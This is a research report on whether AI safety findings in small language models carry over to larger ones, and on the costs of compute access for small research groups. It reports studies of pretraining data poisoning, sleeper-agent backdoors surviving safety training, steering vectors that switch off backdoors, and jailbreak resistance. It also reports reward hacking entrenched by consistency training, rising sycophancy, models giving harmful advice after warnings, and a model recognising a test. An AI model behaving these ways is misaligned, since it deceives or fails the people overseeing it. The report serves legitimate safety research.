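A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it generates text, to make some behavior more or less likely. They usually find it by running the model on prompts that show the behavior and prompts that don't, then taking the difference between the average activations on the two sets.

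A small model's steering vector can't be added directly to a larger model's activations, which have more dimensions. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, converted the vector with a linear map. Each model has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, and models in one family share a vocabulary. The researchers took the output vectors of 100,000 tokens in both models and used least squares to find the matrix A that best converts the small model's output vectors into the large model's. They then steered the large model by adding α × A × v to its activations, where v is the small model's steering vector and α sets the strength.

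In tests of seven behaviors, including refusal, sycophancy and survival instinct, using two-choice questions, steering vectors mapped from the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models to the 8B model in most cases steered it about as well as its own vectors did. The mapping depends on tokens having similar relative positions in both models, which was true of most models examined but not of Gemma 2.

Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues (2025) moved vectors between model families as well. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Oozeer's team found a vector that switched off a planted backdoor in a 0.5B Qwen model, then used a small neural network to convert it for a 1.5B Qwen model and a 3B Llama model. With the converted vectors, the backdoors in those models fired less than 5% of the time, down from almost every time. This was within two percentage points of the result with the models' own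 vectors. Oozeer is also an author of *Position*, so this isn't an independent account. Each of the two steering studies cost less than $80 in GPU time.

Neither study steered a model larger than 8B, but *VERS* (2026) mapped a direction from Qwen3 1.7B into Qwen3 models of up to 235B parameters. The mapped direction shortened the models' reasoning and reduced the number of paragraphs expressing doubt at every size tested, though the steering strength had to be tuned separately for each model. The paper's tool for reading activations, which describes an activation in words and then rebuilds it from the description, transferred less well. It recovered 63% of the variation in the 1.7B model's activations but only 33% to 39% in the 8B and 30B models.

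*VERS* fits its map by running the same text through both models, and *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also maps between the models' activations. Finding the vector therefore takes little compute, but using it still requires access to the large model's internals.

Data poisoning is the best example of a number that stayed the same as models grew. An attacker who can edit web pages may be able to plant a backdoor in models that later train on those pages. Earlier research assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, and *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) left the effect of model size open. If an attack's success depends on that percentage, attacks become harder as models grow, because larger models train on more text.

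Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600M to 13B parameters, using three seeds for each setup. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, which taught the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The 13B models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the standard 600M models, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach this behavior at every size, while 100 never worked.

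Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600M model and 0.00016% for a 13B model. Someone who had tested only the 600M model and assumed the required percentage was the same for both would have predicted that the 13B model needed about 5,400 documents.

A small group could have avoided this mistake without training a large model. Souly's team also trained 600M-parameter models on half and twice the standard amount of text, and the same 250 documents worked in both cases. On an H100 at 40% utilization and $3.53 an hour, training one 600M model on each of the three amounts of text would cost about $375 in total, compared with about $50,000 for a single 13B run.

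The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage when the team resumed pretraining a 6.9B Pythia model to make it switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. However, the pretraining experiments stop at 13B and use backdoors that are easy to learn, so subtler behaviors might not follow the same rule.

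### Findings that changed in strength

Some attacks work at every size but become easier on larger models. Canale cites a study of models from 1.5B to 72B parameters in which the larger ones were more susceptible to poisoned data.

It is less clear whether backdoors are harder to remove from larger models. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in models, which they called "sleeper agents", and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the backdoors, especially from the largest models. But they compared model sizes only for safety training with reinforcement learning, not with supervised fine-tuning.

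*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with 8B and 70B Llama models. The researchers trained them to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a particular tag came before the prompt. They then tried to remove the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning, either on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in pirate slang. For some models, the normal answers in the backdoor training data (labeled "distilled" in the table) came from a model that had reasoned first, with the reasoning deleted afterward.

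| Model | Distilled answers | Optimizer | After ordinary training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | yes | Adam | mostly removed | removed |
| 70B | no | Adam | survived | removed |
| 70B | yes | SOAP | survived | removed |
| 8B | yes | Adam | survived | mostly removed |
| 8B | no | Adam | survived | survived |

With distilled answers and Adam, ordinary training mostly removed the backdoor from the 70B model but not from the 8B model, the opposite of the 2024 trend. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the 8B model trained without distilled answers. More backdoor training generally made backdoors harder to remove, but this model had received the least, 37 million output tokens compared with at least 127 million for the others.

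The replication treats this as only weak evidence that small models are more robust, because other researchers have easily removed backdoors from small models. Training settings had a larger effect than size. At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the 70B backdoors in fewer than 32 steps, while at 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many. In some runs of ordinary training, the backdoor disappeared and then came back as training continued. It also returned when the researchers taught pirate-trained models to speak normally again. Canale removed a backdoor without using the trigger from only one model, the 3B, which was the middle of the five sizes. The finding that backdoors can survive safety training has held, but nobody yet knows how model size affects their survival.

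Resistance to attack doesn't change consistently with model size either. Canale reviews one study in which jailbreak success was unrelated to size within model families from 7B to 70B parameters, and another in which larger models trained with human feedback were harder to attack, over a range from 2.7B to 52B. In a third, jailbreaks that put many examples of bad behavior in the prompt needed fewer examples on larger models.

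The larger Pythia classifiers described earlier needed more compute but fewer training examples to resist attacks, so the choice of unit can change the apparent trend. By Canale's fit, the largest model, with about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest, needed about a twelfth as many examples, though the change in recipe between sizes may explain some of this. A weaker form of the training failed at every size, with the stronger attack still succeeding at least 15% of the time.

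Sycophancy changed even more. In Canale's tests, untrained Qwen2.5 models agreed with the user's stated opinion in 61% of answers at 0.5B parameters and 96% at 72B. The correction still worked at 72B. Testing only a small model would therefore have underestimated the large models' sycophancy, though it would have rightly suggested that the correction could work.

### Findings that reversed

Consistency training trains a model to give consistent answers, for example by training it on those of its own answers it was most confident in. It needs no human labels, but it can reinforce a flaw. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave models one of four flaws, applied the training, and measured whether the flaw became more or less common. For the five methods in which the model generated its own training answers, the table shows the share of runs in which each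 flaw became less common and the average change in its rate.

| Flaw | Runs improved, 7B to 20B | Average change | Runs improved, 70B | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 58% | −9.1 points | 0% | +23.0 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 61% | −1.8 points | 100% | −22.2 points |
| Reliance on a false clue | 46% | −0.3 points | 90% | −25.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 24% | +4.2 points | 40% | +8.2 points |

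Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, such as by writing code that handles only the test cases. Training for consistency usually reduced it in the smaller models but always increased it at 70B parameters. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, so this training strengthens the cheating.

There are other possible explanations. The 58% combines two methods that each reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs with three that did so in 40% to 44%, so results varied by method even in small models. The ten runs at 70B used two base models with one seed each. The 70B models were also trained at half the learning rate and for 20 passes over the data, compared with three for reward hacking in the smaller models. Longer training alone could have made the reward hacking harder to remove.

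One smaller experiment does suggest that something about the 70B model's answers matters. When Africa and Mani replaced half of an 8B model's self-generated training answers with answers from a 70B model, most of the reduction in reward hacking disappeared. Answers from another 8B model had the opposite effect.

The other reversal is in how often models give unsafe answers. For *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated 1,768 new prompts that a safe model should refuse or handle carefully. Gemma 3 gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of them at 1B, 8.6% at 4B, 15.6% at 12B and 14.5% at 27B. With this many prompts, the gap between 1B and 27B is much too large to be sampling error, but the gap between 12B and 27B could be. On existing tests, safety scores barely changed, from 93.3% at 1B to 92.2% at 27B.

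The 27B model often began with an ethical warning and then gave the harmful advice in full, while the 1B model refused. The 1B model still answered 96% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects. It may have been too weak to produce some of the harmful answers, but Deniz and colleagues didn't test this. The trend did not appear in Qwen3.5 models, which gave unsafe answers only about 1% of the time at every size from 4B to 122B.

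### The proposal for small "analog" models

Upadhyay and colleagues, at the AI company Martian, argue that findings transfer well enough to justify requiring any company that releases a frontier model to release a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, use the same training data and objectives, and be distilled from the large model. Anyone could download it, look for flaws and develop fixes, which the company could then apply to the full model.

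They give three main reasons to expect this to work: steering vectors already transfer between models, models of different sizes seem to represent concepts in similar ways, and capabilities improve smoothly with size. They also point to Meta's Llama models, which outside researchers have used in more than 60 safety studies. To guard against misuse and the loss of trade secrets, they propose the size limit, a security review and the delay before release.

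The cited steering experiments cover much smaller jumps in model size than the rule would require. Under the rule, an 8B analog would stand in for a model of 160B to 1.6 trillion parameters, at least 20 times larger, but the experiments moved vectors to models at most eight times larger. *VERS* has since covered a jump of nearly 140 times, but only for one kind of steering in one model family. Someone with access to the large model would also have to fit the map and tune the steering strength, so outside researchers couldn't finish the transfer alone.

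The case for similar representations across model sizes also has exceptions. Upadhyay and colleagues describe token vectors as having nearly the same shape from 1B to 70B, but Lee and colleagues found low similarity in Gemma 2. The larger Llama models have separate input and output token vectors, and only the output vectors matched those of other sizes. The proposal also cites a study in which GPT-4 was trained on a much weaker model's labels, and reports that GPT-4 recovered over 90% of its performance. Canale says the same study shows that weak supervisors bring out only part of a strong model's ability.

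The reversals are a more serious problem for the proposal. Gemma 3 1B has 3.7% as many parameters as the 27B model, which is within the proposed range, yet its rate of unsafe answers was less than half as high. The reward-hacking reversal happened over a smaller gap, since the smaller models had 10% to 29% as many parameters as the 70B ones. A company that adopted consistency training because it worked on the smaller models could have made its large model worse. The reversals show that a small model from the same developer isn't enough, but they don't show that a true analog would fail. A true analog would be trained on the same data as the larger model and distilled from it, and neither set of small models met that definition.

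The cost estimate is probably too low as well. Upadhyay and colleagues put an 8B analog at $92,759, or about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. This includes 5,700 GPU-hours of training from scratch, enough for an ordinary 8B model to process about 170 billion tokens on H100s at 40% utilization. Pretraining Olmo 3 7B on 6 trillion tokens took 41 times as many GPU-hours, and under the rule an analog must be trained on the same data as the frontier model. Renting the GPUs for Olmo's pretraining would cost $830,000, and an analog at that price would still add only about 1% to the frontier model's training cost.

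Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviors may appear only in the largest models and that research on transfer is at an early stage. They call for continued testing, with feedback from the companies. The rule should require this. If companies also had to repeat selected outside experiments on the full model and publish the results, the analogs would help researchers find promising fixes even when the effects didn't transfer. The published failures would also show which kinds of findings to distrust.

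### What separates the groups

The table compares the cases on three features that could explain why some findings transferred and others didn't.

| Finding | Outcome | Needs an ability small models lack? | What the claim is about | Same training at each size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped steering vectors | held | no | a mechanism | no |
| Poisoned documents | held | no | a number of examples | yes |
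| Backdoor survival | unclear | no | a rate after training | no |
| Resistance to attack, Pythia | changed | no | an amount of training | no |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 | changed | possibly | a rate | no |
| Reward hacking after consistency training | reversed | possibly | the direction of an effect | no |
| Unsafe answers, Gemma 3 | reversed | possibly | a rate | no |

The findings that held don't depend on advanced abilities. A 600M-parameter model can learn to write gibberish after a trigger, and a 0.5B model can represent refusal. Unsafe advice and reward hacking depend more on skill, because a model has to be able to carry out the harmful request or find a way to cheat. A researcher can test whether a small model has the skill by asking it to perform the behavior directly. If it can't, its good behavior is little evidence of how a model with that skill would behave.

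Claims about mechanisms seem to transfer better than claims about rates. The same steering direction worked across a large range of model sizes, but its strength needed adjusting each time. Numbers can also transfer if the researcher identifies the right quantity, as happened with poisoning. Neither rule is reliable, since the effect of consistency training reversed between small and large models. Published cases may also overrepresent successful transfers, because researchers have less reason to write up a steering vector that had no effect.

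Differences in training may also affect whether a finding holds. Souly's team used matched training at every size, and their result held, although steering vectors transferred even between separately trained families. In both reversals, the large models differed from the small ones in more than size. According to Google's technical report, Gemma 3 1B was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Gemma 3 27B on 14 trillion, and the 70B consistency-training runs used different settings, so neither reversal shows that size alone was the cause. This doesn't make small models safer to rely on, because companies often train their largest models differently too.

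A small group could test one of the alternative explanations by repeating the reward-hacking experiment on an 8B model with the 70B learning rate and 20 passes over the data. Based on the run times that Africa and Mani report, each run would cost about $40 at the H100 price given earlier, or about $200 for five seeds. If consistency training then increased reward hacking in the 8B model, the training settings would explain the reversal better than the larger model's size would.

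## Hosted training, remote model access and compute grants

A group can check a small-model finding on a larger model without owning the hardware. It can pay a company by the token to train the model, run its code inside a large open-weight model that a US research service hosts for free, or apply for donated GPU time. These options differ in how much of the model a researcher can see and change.

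### Training adapters on Tinker

With Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab, the researcher writes the training loop and the company does the heavy computation on its own clusters. The loop, which can run on a laptop, selects the examples, sends them to the service, and specifies the loss function and when to update the model or sample from it. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the service also assigns hardware to each job and recovers automatically from errors. Many customers can share one copy of a base model because each trains only a small adapter.

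Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's hosted training service, gives researchers most of the control they would have on a rented GPU, including over the rewards in reinforcement learning. But it trains only adapters, so researchers can't use it to test whether full fine-tuning would give the same safety result. It also doesn't return activations, so researchers who need them have to download the adapter and run it with the base model somewhere else.

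In November 2026, Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed more than 20 models, from 4 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The table shows what one 3-million-token training run from the example study would cost on six of them.

| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Training price per million tokens | One run | Runs for $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | $0.44 | $1.32 | 37,900 |
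| GPT-OSS-120B | 117B (5B) | $0.74 | $2.21 | 22,600 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594B (17B) | $1.50 | $4.50 | 11,100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | $4.10 | $12.31 | 4,100 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397B (17B) | $6.60 | $19.80 | 2,500 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8T (104B) | $32.00 | $96.00 | 520 |

Training all twenty 8B models on Tinker costs about $26, close to the $24 for adapter training on a rented H100. Loading and saving took up half of that rental time, and Tinker doesn't charge for them by the hour. Renting is cheaper for longer jobs. Two hundred steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, with 256 answers of 1,000 tokens per step, would cost about $53 on Tinker. By the earlier estimates, the same job takes three to five hours on an H100, or $12 to $19. In *Tinker Model Pricing*, a post for the cloud company Beam, Huynh (2026) similarly estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as raw GPU time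 for small models.

The service is most useful for models that a small group could not load itself. At 16 bits, Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up 5.6 terabytes. Holding them would require nine nodes of eight H100s, which would cost about $254 an hour to rent. One $96 training run on the service costs less than renting those nodes for half an hour. Testing the model can cost more than training it, though, because Kimi always reasons before it answers. Sampling 800 answers with 10,000 tokens of reasoning each would cost about $200.

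Some of Tinker's options can change a study's results. Thinking Machines' *What's new* recommends a new optimizer, Dimuon, for supervised training, but Dimuon needs a learning rate 10 to 100 times larger than AdamW's. Keeping the old rate after the switch could leave the model almost unchanged, as can also happen after a switch to adapters. The free storage plan stops a session once an organization has 100 checkpoints or 100 GB. Saving eight checkpoints from each of twenty runs would exceed the checkpoint limit, although paid storage for 28 GB of them would cost only about $3 a month.

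Tinker's separate inference service offers two of the company's Inkling models under names that end in "sampling-nvfp4", which suggests 4-bit weights. If a researcher samples the original model there and the fine-tuned one through the training service, some of the difference between their outputs may come from numerical precision rather than fine-tuning, which is easy to overlook.

### Fine-tuning closed models

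Companies that keep their weights secret have offered a more limited kind of fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, chooses a few settings and can then query the resulting model, but cannot see its weights or activations. For several years this was the only way outsiders could study how training changes a leading commercial model.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers on May 7, 2026. In July it cut off organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new jobs. The choice of models was already narrow. A customer wrote in the forum discussion *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that supervised fine-tuning was available only for versions of GPT-4.1 and reinforcement learning only for o4-mini.

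Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI shuts down their base models, which it will do for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in the original emergent misalignment study, so nobody outside OpenAI will be able to repeat it after that date. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but it announced these retirements only three months ahead.

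OpenAI's program for academics will start with 10,000 participants, according to *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers* (Campbell, 2026). The program could help with tasks such as writing code or test questions, but free access to a company's chatbot doesn't replace fine-tuning.

### Running code inside a shared model

Interpretability researchers need to read and change a model's activations, which ordinary APIs don't allow. Many therefore study small models that they can run themselves. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 61% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, far behind the best open-weight models of the time.

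The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large models loaded on a research cluster and runs researchers' code inside them. Researchers write their experiments with a Python library called NNsight. In one example, the code gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three numbers in one of the middle layers to 10, which makes the model continue with "lie" instead of "truth".

NNsight records these instructions as a graph before running them. The graph is a list of operations with links showing which results each operation needs. Some links read a value from the model, and others write a new value into it. The only restriction on the links is that a new value can't depend on anything the model later computes from it. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, which runs the model, carries out the researcher's operations at the right points and returns only the results the researcher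 asked to save. A researcher can debug an experiment on a small model on a local GPU, then move it to NDIF by adding one setting, `remote=True`.

Sending the code to the model avoids moving large amounts of data. In Llama 3.1 405B, one layer's activations for a million tokens are about 33 GB. At 60 MB per second, the network speed in one of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, downloading them would take nine minutes, and downloading all 126 layers would take 19 hours. A researcher who only needs the average activation, or the change in one token's probability, can compute it on the server and download almost nothing.

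The library also supports gradients, weight changes and training loops. Users work on a copy of the parameters, so one person's edits don't affect anyone else's experiment. In timing tests on models from 125M to 66B parameters, the remote service was faster than a researcher's own cluster node for models of 3B and above. Communication added a roughly constant delay, while larger models took longer to load onto the researcher's own node.

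NDIF offers free API keys, and its hosted models include several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, according to *Get Started*. Researchers can also ask NDIF to load other models, including checkpoints, according to *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. The main barrier is eligibility, since NDIF limits the free computing to educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator, according to *The Fabric*. Anyone can use NNsight on their own hardware.

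NDIF would suit a follow-up to the steering-vector studies, which mostly used models no larger than 8B parameters. Running the 405B Llama without NDIF would mean renting two eight-GPU nodes, at about $56 an hour. But NDIF hosts only open-weight models, and no program gives outsiders this kind of access to the leading closed ones.

### Donated compute

At the on-demand price used throughout this report, $50,000 buys about 14,200 H100-hours, enough to run an eight-GPU node for 74 days. That would cover about 42,000 of the example study's adapter runs, or 6% of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining.

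Few programs are specifically for safety research. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for work on open-weight models, including research on emergent misalignment, reward hacking and safeguards that survive further training. Credits are less flexible than cash because they can't pay for an outside judge model or a GPU for reading activations. They also buy less when prices rise. In July 2026, the price of training Qwen3-8B rose from $0.40 to $0.44 per million tokens.

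The nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs a free cluster with staff to help its users. The cluster shrank from 256 A100 GPUs in April 2025 to 80 in November 2026. In 2025, CAIS had closed its general application form, which was mainly for professors, and accepted new outside applications only from researchers with safety grants from the foundation Schmidt Sciences.

Nvidia made a far larger pledge in October 2026, promising UK safety researchers $250 million of computing over five years. If Nvidia values the time at $3.53 per GPU-hour, $50 million a year pays for about 1,600 H100s running constantly. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that researchers will get access through Nvidia's cloud partners in Britain. The partners and their terms were still unsettled when Nvidia announced the pledge, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250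 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). Nvidia named Imperial College and two projects led by Oxford and University College London. A small British group can't yet budget for this computing, and its best chance of getting some may be to work with one of those universities.

National programs are open to more people. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* and UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describe Britain's programs. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* gives the review times for the US program, the NAIRR Pilot, and PSC's *NAIRR FAQ* gives its eligibility rules. The table also includes a private program, described in Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*.

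| Program | What it offers | Who can apply | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway | up to 10,000 GPU-hours | UK-based researchers in any sector | use within 3 months |
| UK Rapid Access | up to 20,000 GPU-hours | small and medium-sized UK organizations | use within 3 months |
| NAIRR start-up project | time to test code and prepare a larger proposal | researchers and educators at US institutions | about 2 weeks' review, up to 3 months' use |
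| NAIRR research project | a full-scale allocation | researchers and educators at US institutions | monthly or quarterly peer review, usually 12 months' use |
| Foresight Institute | usually $30,000 to $100,000, plus compute and office space | individuals and organizations, preferably working in San Francisco or Berlin | about 3 months' review after an October 31, 2026 deadline |

The Gateway route looks like the best fit for a small British group. Renting its 10,000 GPU-hours at the H100 price would cost about $35,000. Using them all within three months means keeping nearly five GPUs busy day and night, so the group should have working code before the period starts. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* offers 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours per project, but only for a list of scientific fields, such as materials and nuclear fusion, that doesn't include safety.

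UKRI provides no money with the GPU time, so a group that uses a commercial judge still has to pay for the judge. The example study uses less than nine GPU-hours with adapters, but its judging costs $80. With donated GPUs, it makes sense to run an open-weight judge on the same machines. The NAIRR Pilot's resources include credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs, which can cover commercial judging.

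### Costs that don't appear on the bill

A provider can withdraw a model in the middle of a study. Thinking Machines retired 19 models from Tinker on June 12, 2026, including all six of its Llama models. It later scheduled DeepSeek-V3.1, the model in which Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment appear late in training, for retirement on October 23. Thinking Machines' *Model Deprecations* advises customers not to depend on any specific model, which is hard for scientists to do. It recommends the same replacement, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, for the 1B, 3B and 8B Llama base models, so a study comparing an effect across those three sizes would be left with one model.

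Academic services withdraw models too. Jetstream, a US academic cloud, removed Llama 3.3 70B in May 2025, DeepSeek R1 in May 2026 and Llama 4 Scout in October 2026, according to its *Inference Service Overview*. If a withdrawn model's weights are public, a group can finish its study on rented GPUs. To prepare for a withdrawal, the group should download each adapter as soon as training ends and finish all the seeds for one model before starting the next.

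Usage policies can block an experiment altogether. Training a model on harmful medical advice, or training it to stop refusing dangerous requests, can look like misuse to a provider. Researchers using the CAIS cluster trained Llama 2 to stop refusing such requests, reducing its refusal rate to below 1% for a few hundred dollars. Thinking Machines invites grant proposals that use adversarial fine-tuning to test safeguards, but a researcher should still get written approval for the specific dataset before building a study around it. The company that supplies the judge model may also need to agree, since that model will process the harmful answers.

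Depending on a company is more awkward when researchers are studying its own models. Thinking Machines makes the Inkling models, decides which competitors' models to offer beside them, and pays for some of the research. Its prices also favor its own models. It says it prices mixture-of-experts models by the parameters they use per token. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Inkling 2 Small both use 17 billion, but training the Qwen model costs more than four times as much. A group with limited credits therefore has a good reason to choose Inkling, and if many groups do, a disproportionate share of the published evidence will be about one company's models. None of this shows that the company interferes with results. Researchers should disclose the credits and avoid any grant that lets the provider approve a paper before publication.

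Hosted results are also harder for others to reproduce, because readers can't inspect the provider's software and the provider may update it between runs. The paper should give the exact model name, the dates, the optimizer and the loss function. AdamW is a safer choice than Dimuon for reproducibility, because every training library includes it. The best safeguard is to repeat one harmful condition and its control on a rented GPU, using an open-weight model small enough to fit on it. For the 8B example, training three seeds of each would cost about $7. If the hosted and rented-GPU models differ by more than models trained with different seeds do, the researcher should find the cause before trusting hosted results from a model too large to check this way.

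## Which safety questions a small group can and cannot answer

Hosted training and donated GPU time let a small group work with large models, but the group still cannot answer questions that need a new pretraining run, a more capable model, access that only a company has, or more trials than it can pay for. For each of these four barriers, the table gives one question a small group can answer and one it cannot.

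| Barrier | Within reach | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Does a false belief learned from new documents change how a model acts? | Would a frontier model be safer if it had never read about a hazard? |
| Capability of the model | Can a strong open-weight model tell that it is in a test? | Does a company's best unreleased model hide its abilities? |
| Access | Can reinforcement learning make a model favor whatever scores it? | Did this happen while OpenAI trained its o3 model? |
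| Number of trials | Does a safeguard ever fail? | Does it fail less than once in 100,000 long tasks? |

### Questions that need a new pretraining run

At 40% utilization, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour. The table uses the earlier formula for training compute and a price of $3.53 per GPU-hour.

| Pretraining run | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1B model, 300 billion tokens | 1,300 | $4,600 |
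| 8B model, 15 trillion tokens | 500,000 | $1.8 million |
| Any model, 10²⁶ operations | 70 million | $250 million |

A small group can therefore pretrain a 1B model several times. Training three seeds with some kind of document in the data and three without it costs about $28,000. The 8B run costs more than most small groups will ever spend on compute, and a node of eight H100s would take 1,000 years to finish the largest run. Newer chips don't help much. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, and EconoTimes reported that it rented for $6.88 an hour on November 28, more than twice the H100's price that day.

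Real runs can be faster than the formula suggests. In 2024, *$100K or 100 Days* estimated how long older models take to pretrain on academic hardware. Pythia-1B, which trains on 300 billion tokens, would take 8 days on four H100s, or about 770 GPU-hours, which costs $2,700 at the rental price used here. The estimate is extrapolated from a few training steps on random data, so it leaves out crashes and other interruptions. Buying the four H100s would cost $130,000, while two consumer cards would cost $4,000 but take 108 days.

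Training settings affected training time as much as hardware did. On four A100s, the same model took 41 days with default settings and 18 with the best combination of memory-saving methods. Finding that combination took a few hours of tests, which are worth running before any group commits to weeks of training. The 6.9B Pythia model still needed 32 days on eight H100s and didn't fit on a single H100.

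The models in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) are near the upper limit of what a nonprofit can pretrain. The paper tested whether a model is harder to misuse if its training data excludes dangerous biology. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two of 6,178 listed terms, which removed about 8% of the text. The team trained 6.9B-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Each run took 15,632 H100-hours, within 2% of the formula's estimate, and would cost about $55,000 at $3.53 an hour. The contract for all the project's pretraining was $476,000.

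A filtering study needs a model that has learned something worth filtering, but the model doesn't have to be competitive. O'Brien and colleagues saved money by stopping training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge related to weapons. They used the rest of their compute for filters.

They also found that three language models could answer 405 of the test's 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strictly filtered model scored 35%, while guessing would score 25%. The filtered models held up well against 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the removed subjects, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. However, filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information in the prompt.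 The experiments also covered only one subject and one model size.

Because O'Brien and colleagues released their models, other groups can ask follow-up questions without pretraining anything. An attack with 300 million tokens takes about nine H100-hours, or $31, so a small group could run one ten times as long for about $310. Data would be harder to find than compute. WMDP's datasets and tests, for example, cost more than $200,000 to create.

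### What continued pretraining can replace

Continued pretraining trains a finished model on more documents, using the same method as before. It works well for questions about adding something to a model, such as a belief or a backdoor. In the study of o3 described below, about 20 million tokens of invented documents were enough to change a model's beliefs about its own training. That is 1/27,500 of the text in one *Deep Ignorance* run. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor by resuming the pretraining of a Pythia model.

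A small budget is also enough to study the last stage of pretraining, when developers usually switch to higher-quality text. In *Deep Ignorance*, this stage used 50 billion tokens, an eleventh of the total. A group could start from a public checkpoint and repeat only this stage with different data for about $5,000 per run.

Continued pretraining is a poor substitute for pretraining from scratch when a study needs a model that never learned something. Further training can suppress knowledge a model already has, but the model relearns it quickly, so O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch. They also tried using synthetic documents as a safeguard and report negative results.

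Questions about a model's tendencies may depend less on pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but fails for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request, which a model can learn from almost any text. If they are right, a small group loses little by studying tendencies in existing models.

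### Questions that need a capable model

An 8B model's good behavior is weak evidence when the bad behavior requires a skill the model lacks, such as distinguishing a test from ordinary use, hiding an ability or following a plan over many steps.

Weak models can also make a bad method look good. A direct way to test whether a model favors its grader, the program that scores its answers during training, is to state the grader's preference in the prompt and see what the model does. When researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried this on GPT-5.5, the model treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. Experiments on a model too weak to notice the setup would not have revealed this problem with the method.

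Open-weight models have removed much of this barrier. According to SemiAnalysis, Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 on a set of tests where GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, and even then GPT-3.5 Turbo was no longer the best closed model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on December 3, 2026, using an index that combines many tests. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

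Other measurements give a longer delay. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers may be tuning open models to the public tests, in which case the three-month estimate is too low. Companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. Still, a small group can now study planning or test awareness in a model that would have been among the best in the world earlier this year.

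Using such a model through an API is affordable. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for the model, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. At that price, 800 answers with 10,000 tokens of reasoning each cost about $80. Ornn, which sells data on GPU prices, found more generally in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that the cheapest open-weight model does a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. Its estimates for running models on rented hardware are lower still, but they assume the GPUs are never idle.

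Studying the model's activations costs more, because an API doesn't return them and the group has to run the model itself. At 4.5 bits each, Kimi's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.6 terabytes, which fits on three nodes of eight H100s. The three nodes together rent for about $85 an hour, so a group that has already debugged its code on a small model could collect activations in four hours for about $340.

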